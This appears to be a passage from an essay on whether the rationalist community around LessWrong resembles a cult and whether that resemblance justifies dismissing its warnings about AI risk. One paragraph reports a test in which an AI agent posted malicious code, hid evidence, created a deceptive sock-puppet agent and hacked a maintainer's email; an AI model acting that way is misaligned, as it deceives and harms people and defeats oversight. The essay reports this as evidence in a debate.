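It's hard to know whether any of this changed what newcomers thought. Matt had posted traffic figures for the landing pages, but those don't show whether visitors thought they had found a cult. The edits also left the Sequences unchanged. A 2025 Asterisk article partly blamed the community's marketing for its dysfunctional groups, especially an implicit promise in the Sequences that people who learned to think better could solve all their problems and help shape humanity's future. Several interviewees thought the Sequences supplied the raw material for a cult, although the article's writer noted that Yudkowsky had shown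 little interest in running one.

### "Phyg"

Some members wrote "phyg" instead of "cult" so that search engines wouldn't connect LessWrong with cults. "Phyg" is "cult" with each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet.

The April 2012 post "Our Phyg Is Not Exclusive Enough" called for stricter standards for participants and complained about bad posts on AI and philosophy by people who hadn't read the existing material. Some members agreed. One thought members should press each other harder to read the Sequences, and even to agree with them "in a horrifying manner".

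A lawyer who had read most of the core posts, but not the Sequences in order, replied that higher barriers would exclude people like him. He accepted that they would improve technical discussion, but thought they would make it harder to spread better reasoning to more people. Another member, who was still partway through the Sequences but had already earned more than 1,000 points from other users' votes, said that the barriers were high enough and that fear of downvotes had been the biggest obstacle to posting at all. The author answered that people who hadn't read everything were welcome if they didn't say anything stupid, and denied having proposed any particular rule.

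Disguising the word probably did little good. Google's suggestions reflect searches, so replacing a word on LessWrong's pages wouldn't directly change them. It might have helped a little if some of the searches came from readers looking for LessWrong's own essays on cults, or if it kept threads like Maxwell's out of the results. One commenter found the search-engine argument laughable but thought the replacement word was cute and harmless. Another asked whether anything could make the group look more like a cult than banning the word "cult" and downvoting people who used it. The same commenter thought it looked just as bad to expect newcomers to read a million words by one man, and agree with most of them, before they spoke.

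As an example of what worried people, a contributor to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong said that a programmer had emailed him in alarm about an essay by Gwern on how sabotaging computer-chip factories might delay dangerous AI. He had tried to reassure the programmer that Gwern had no intention of attacking anyone, though the essay could reasonably alarm a reader whatever Gwern intended. He advised members that not publishing such plans would do more for their reputation than disguising the word "cult" as "phyg".

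"Phyg" survived as a joke. The LessWrong Wiki's *Phyg* page is a few lines long and begins with the statement that LessWrong "may or may not be" a phyg, with the word "cult" crossed out.

### New organisations and a new name

Part of the structural proposal came about. The Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that runs courses in reasoning, started in 2012, giving rationality teaching its own organisation. In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

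Nothing in Maxwell's thread, the April discussion or the later About pages links either change to the complaints about cultishness. Plans for a separation were already under way. One commenter in Maxwell's thread was looking forward to "the separate rationality site", and in April another mentioned the Center for Modern Rationality, the new charity's working name. The separation was only partial, since the two organisations continued to draw on the same community.

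### The same defence in 2025

In 2025, after a critical article in the *New York Times*, a member published a LessWrong post called "No, Rationalism Is Not a Cult". The author searched for "warning signs of a cult" and used the first list that came up, which had ten signs, to avoid picking a favourable one. The author argued that the rationalist community had no central leadership to obey, that people who left usually kept their friends, and that members argued with Yudkowsky all the time. The author conceded only one sign, that followers never feel "good enough". Some rationalists felt guilty about not being rational enough, and the author sometimes did too.

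I'd add at least part of another sign, the existence of books or articles "documenting the abuses of the leader or group". The author took this to mean the group's complaints about how its critics had treated it, and replied that rationalists didn't dwell on such things. But the phrase almost certainly refers to evidence that the group has abused people, and Asterisk's article on the community's dysfunctional groups is at least partly that. The author acknowledged incidents of sexual harassment but confidently denied that mistreatment was more common than elsewhere, without giving figures.

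One commenter answered the same ten questions the way a loyal Mormon might, and the church did nearly as well, although many former members call it a cult. Members of almost any group can explain away most of a checklist, so the result depends heavily on who fills it in.

Another commenter thought this kind of defence was partly why people were suspicious, because threatening groups often argue that they technically don't meet a definition, as when a pyramid-like sales scheme insists it is a legitimate business. The commenter thought rationalists would do better to take open offence at the word "cult" while becoming more conventional in ways that mattered to outsiders, as the Mormons had when they gave up polygamy. Someone objected that this reasoning left an accused group with no good reply, and that a real cult would attack its accuser instead of writing a rebuttal.

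Harmless and harmful groups both write rebuttals, so a rebuttal is weak evidence either way. Admitting specific faults is more informative. A reader who had created an account just to comment said the post would have been easier to trust if its author had admitted that some of the community's norms were worrying. One member agreed that the community should discuss specific problems, and suggested making every new member read a written record of bad things that had happened there. Another liked the idea of a warnings document but didn't want to make it compulsory, and worried that an incomplete one would give people a false sense of security.

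## From "it looks like a cult" to dismissing AI risk

Maxwell worried that the cult impression was costing LessWrong readers. It can also give people a reason to ignore what the group was warning them about. The argument goes like this:

1. The people who warn about AI look like a cult.
2. Groups that look like that are usually wrong or harmful.
3. So we can set their warnings aside without examining them.

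Few critics put it so bluntly, and "wrong or harmful" combines two separate charges. How a group treats its members doesn't determine whether it is right about AI. In *Book Review*, Aaronson describes Tom Chivers, a journalist who wrote a book about the rationalists, as asking both whether they were "just an unusually nerdy doomsday cult" and whether they might be right.

### Who has made the argument

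Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, came closest to making the whole argument, in a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked his audience to imagine that visitors in funny robes say a UFO is coming in two years, and that after an hour of talking to them you can't find a flaw in their case. If you take what he called the inside view and judge only their arguments, you should believe them. If you take the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that they're a cult. He said the visitors would have a brilliant argument for ignoring that instinct, but he dismissed it as "the inside view talking."

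Cegłowski first addressed the substance of *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine might rapidly improve itself until nobody could control it. He replied, among other things, that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it can be maximised, and that intelligence doesn't give you control over others, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a cat carrier. He then turned to the culture, calling belief in a godlike AI "Religion 2.0", with its own promise of immortality, urgency and need for money. He concluded that all this should make people "hesitate to take it seriously", which is milder than saying they should refuse to consider the argument.

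Many of Cegłowski's outside arguments are about what the belief does to believers. He thought it made rich technologists grandiose and distracted them from surveillance and poverty. Those effects would be worth worrying about even if the danger from AI were real, so they can't show that it isn't. His opening example also fits poorly with the outside view. In 1945, physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. That sounds like something a doomsday cult would fear, but the physicists dealt with it by doing the calculation. Cegłowski's answer was that they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas we don't understand minds. That is a reason to be unsure about AI, but it doesn't depend on whether the people who worry about AI look like a cult.

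Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, declared in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that "AI risk" had become a cult. He took Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a sudden transformation of the world is coming, and inserted AI terms in square brackets to show how well it fitted. He wrote that the cult's "extreme beliefs" should not "determine the future of laws and society".

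Andreessen also argued against the warnings directly, saying that AI is a machine with no goals of its own and that nobody had offered a test that could prove the warnings wrong. The cult charge adds nothing to these arguments. He used it to explain why believers sound so extreme, and we need that explanation only if we already agree that they are mistaken. He also wrote that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", but by the same reasoning we should discount an AI investor who tells us AI is safe. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, said he saw no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but objected that shouting "you're in a cult" doesn't answer whether it will.

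Cade Metz's New York Times article *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) relies more on imagery. He called Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley, a temple, and compared its weekly readings of the Sequences to Bible study. He quoted Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, who pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and the group's "eccentric vision" and asked "how much more cult-y does it have to be". A group's money and eccentricity don't show how it treats its members. Epstein added that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems and focus on "some fantastical future". This comes close to dismissing the warnings about AI, because it assumes that the future in question is fantastical. Metz himself left open whether the rationalists were right.

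Epstein says the same about the optimists. In *Tech Agnostic*, he pointed out that a later manifesto by Andreessen contains the words "we believe" at least 113 times. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* called that manifesto "a Nicene creed for the cult of progress". If sounding religious were enough to prove someone wrong, both the people who expect AI to kill us and the people who expect it to save us would be wrong. Epstein doesn't treat the religious tone as a refutation. He called himself an agnostic about the "tech religion" in Nautilus, because he often can't tell whether a given technology will do humanity good.

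People were still making the charge in June 2026, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended Cegłowski's talk to new readers and quoted his remark that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". His sentence continues "given our current technology". That qualification matters ten years later because researchers can now run some of the experiments.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in 2026. An agent based on Anthropic's AI model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. This weakens the argument from Hawking's cat, since a program without a body tried to get its way by deceiving a person, though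 it doesn't show that an AI could take over the world. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) had already argued similarly that an AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone online to put it there.

Maxwell's post doesn't seem to have influenced these critics. Cegłowski, Andreessen and Metz never mention it. Andreessen's passage on cults links to a LessWrong post, but it is a member's account of her time at and around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. The critics seem to have come to see the group as a cult independently, Cegłowski from Bostrom's book and the behaviour of Silicon Valley's rich, and Epstein from watching the movement grow at Harvard. This is better evidence that the group strikes outsiders as a cult than Google's search suggestions are.

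### How much the resemblance is worth

Yudkowsky objected that cultishness is "a characteristic of groups more than hypotheses". In the essay on Read the Sequences, he pointed out that lots of New Age believers talk about quantum physics, and that this doesn't count against quantum physics. He is right that a group's manners can't make its claims false, but they can be a clue if groups with those manners turn out to be wrong more often than others. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, writing that it makes sense to demand extra proof of weird ideas.

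An example with invented numbers shows how much such a clue might matter. Suppose small groups make 1,000 alarming claims, and 100 of them are sound. Suppose also that cult-like signs accompany 50% of the sound claims and 80% of the unsound ones, which makes 50 sound claims and 720 unsound ones. Seeing the signs then lowers the chance that a claim is sound from 10% to 50 out of 770, or about 6.5%.

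So the signs count against the claim, but if the claim is that everyone might die, a 6.5% probability is far too high to ignore. To bring the probability below 1%, the signs would have to be more than 11 times as common around unsound claims as around sound ones. That seems unlikely, because anyone who notices a real disaster early will probably also belong to a small, intense group that asks for money.

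LessWrong's jargon, its interest in cryonics and its hopes of a technological paradise largely came from the same transhumanist crowd, so counting them as separate pieces of evidence mostly means counting one fact several times. Five independent signs, each as informative as the one in the example, would bring the 10% down to about 1%, but signs that share an origin should lower it less.

Nobody knows the real numbers. The many failed predictions of the end of the world show how readily people make them. But the historical record could never include a correct one, because nobody would have survived to record it.

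Matthew Graves, whose byline on MIRI's reply to Cegłowski is now Matthew Gray, agreed that people should take some account of how cranky an idea looks, but thought this mattered much less once they had heard the arguments. You might doubt a diagnosis because the doctor looks scruffy, but that no longer matters once you've seen the X-ray and can read it. Graves's own example in the reply was flight. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who relied on that record to bet against the Wright brothers would have lost their money. That is true, but the same person would have won nearly every earlier bet, and only someone who understood the engineering could have known which bet to avoid.

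People who can't read the X-ray face this difficulty, and Cegłowski admitted he was one of them. In his twenties he used to drive home at night listening to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists, and he would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. If bad arguments persuade you that easily, being persuaded by an argument is poor evidence that it's good.

A commenter raised the same problem in the 2010 LessWrong thread where two others had fought over the cult checklists. The commenter imagined a politician who must decide whether to fund an AI project but can't judge the technical case. The AI experts all say there is no danger and that the Institute is a cult, while the Institute says the experts don't understand the problem. Another member had advised "Level up first", meaning that people should learn enough to judge and accept that they can't tell until then. This is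 good advice for a bystander, but it doesn't help a politician who has to vote on the budget.

A third member answered a related point by discounting one of the sceptical experts, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, because he believed in psychic phenomena. This member used much the same reasoning as the cult argument, but to defend the Institute.

I think the politician could reasonably refuse to take the Institute's word for anything. But the impression of a cult is no reason to leave the arguments unexamined. The politician could pay competent people from outside the group to check the arguments and report which ones held up. That would cost very little compared with the project, and it's roughly what Holden Karnofsky did for donors.

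Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published his critique on LessWrong two months after Maxwell's post. He recommended against donating to the Institute and gave specific reasons. He argued that an AI built to pursue a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous if its designers had made any mistake. He also thought the Institute had neglected a safer possibility, "tool" AI, which would show people an answer without acting on it, much as a map program suggests a route. He doubted that the people running the Institute were up to the job. They had few impressive endorsements, rarely tested themselves against the outside world, and seemed to him to overrate their own rationality.

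Karnofsky's complaints about competence overlap with what people in Maxwell's thread called cultish, but he focused on signs of whether an organisation can do what it promises and left out the house and the jargon. The Institute could respond to such criticism, and its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed with much of what Karnofsky said about how it was run. Karnofsky later came to consider AI risk much more important than he had in 2012. Someone who had dismissed the whole subject as a cult's obsession would have had less reason to reconsider it.

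### The groups that did harm

There is better evidence that some groups like this are harmful than that they are usually wrong. For the 2025 Asterisk article, Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with groups in or near the rationalist community. The worst were the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists linked to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, which tried to build a complete theory of psychology, some researchers came to believe in demons and fought one another with occult rituals. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. He taught members that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, and one former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs.

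Academics who study abusive groups often treat the beliefs as secondary and blame isolation, threats and lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their group's beliefs were the core of the problem. Brennan agrees about the Zizians, and attributes their violence to a theory of rational choice that required them always to escalate when threatened. Fear of AI also contributed. It made trivial quarrels feel as if the fate of humanity depended on them, and people without the skills to work on AI safety attached themselves to any project that seemed likely to help, including bad ones.

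This gives some support to people who think the ideas themselves are dangerous to be around. But people in the groups that turned out well had the same fear. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the whole future depended on his learning to program. He learned, became less depressed, and now works as a programmer and donates to charities, including ones that work on AI safety.

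Brennan found that what the members did all day mattered more. In the healthier groups they learned to drive, got jobs, wrote papers or built things, so they could tell whether they were succeeding. In the harmful ones they talked for hours about psychology and one another's feelings. One person recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let your comrades down. Even within Leverage, the team developing a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that spent their days examining one another's minds. Leverage also gave many of its researchers work, housing, therapy and friends, which made it very hard for them to leave. The Institute's visiting fellows had faced a milder version of the same problem.

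Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Brennan is a rationalist who led the community's winter solstice celebration that Metz described in The New York Times, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners. The Zizians have no former members to interview, so Brennan's account of them is partly guesswork. One interviewee suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways, but nobody has the data to check this.

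The harm is real, and a newcomer has good reason to ask who pays the rent before joining a group like this. But the harm is almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a real danger could make people frantic just as easily as an imaginary one. Brennan also advises people to be less confident in a conclusion the longer and more abstract the reasoning behind it, especially when the conclusion is that nothing else matters. That advice does apply to the arguments about AI, and Cegłowski would probably agree with it. It was a fair reason for doubt in 2012, when the case for AI risk was mostly abstract reasoning. It is a weaker reason to doubt evidence such as a test in which an AI agent hacks somebody's email.

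### Warnings from outside the community

The claim that people who warn about AI look like a cult has also become harder to defend. As early as 2017, MIRI replied to Cegłowski that if we insist on judging by appearances, the appearances were pretty good, and listed ten established researchers as examples. One was Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI.

Hinton won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. As jai recounts, he left Google in May 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI, and Bengio published his own warning about rogue AI later that month. Hinton then shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, and according to Fortune (2026) both men warned that their discoveries carried profound risks. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that he and his colleagues had spent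 their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Field reports that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that we don't know how to keep it under control.

At the same event, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He now sits on OpenAI's board, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). But Metz named Christiano among the prominent AI figures influenced by rationalist philosophy, along with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Legg was also on MIRI's 2017 list. Their expertise is real, but if they got the idea partly from the rationalists, their agreement is not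 fully independent confirmation. Hinton's agreement is more independent, since he came to AI through decades of academic research.

Andreessen answered this in 2023 by writing that the cult had "pulled in" some actual industry experts. In a passage about "true believers", he linked to a news story about Hinton leaving Google. Andreessen complained that nobody could say what would prove AI risk false, but his cult charge has the same problem if every expert who agrees with the warning is treated as a member, because no outside support could then count against it.

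Hinton's support doesn't show that the Institute was right in 2012. The Institute mainly feared an AI that rewrote itself while pursuing a badly chosen goal, whereas at the lectures Hinton stressed that training a system to give answers people like doesn't ensure that it has the goals they intended. Other experts disagree with him. Kanebridge News quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who said that many people had "way overhyped" the risk and drawn attention away from more immediate harms. So the politician in the 2010 comment would now face a disagreement among experts instead of a fringe group that all the experts opposed. Knowing what LessWrong looked like to a newcomer doesn't help anyone choose between Hinton and Mitchell.
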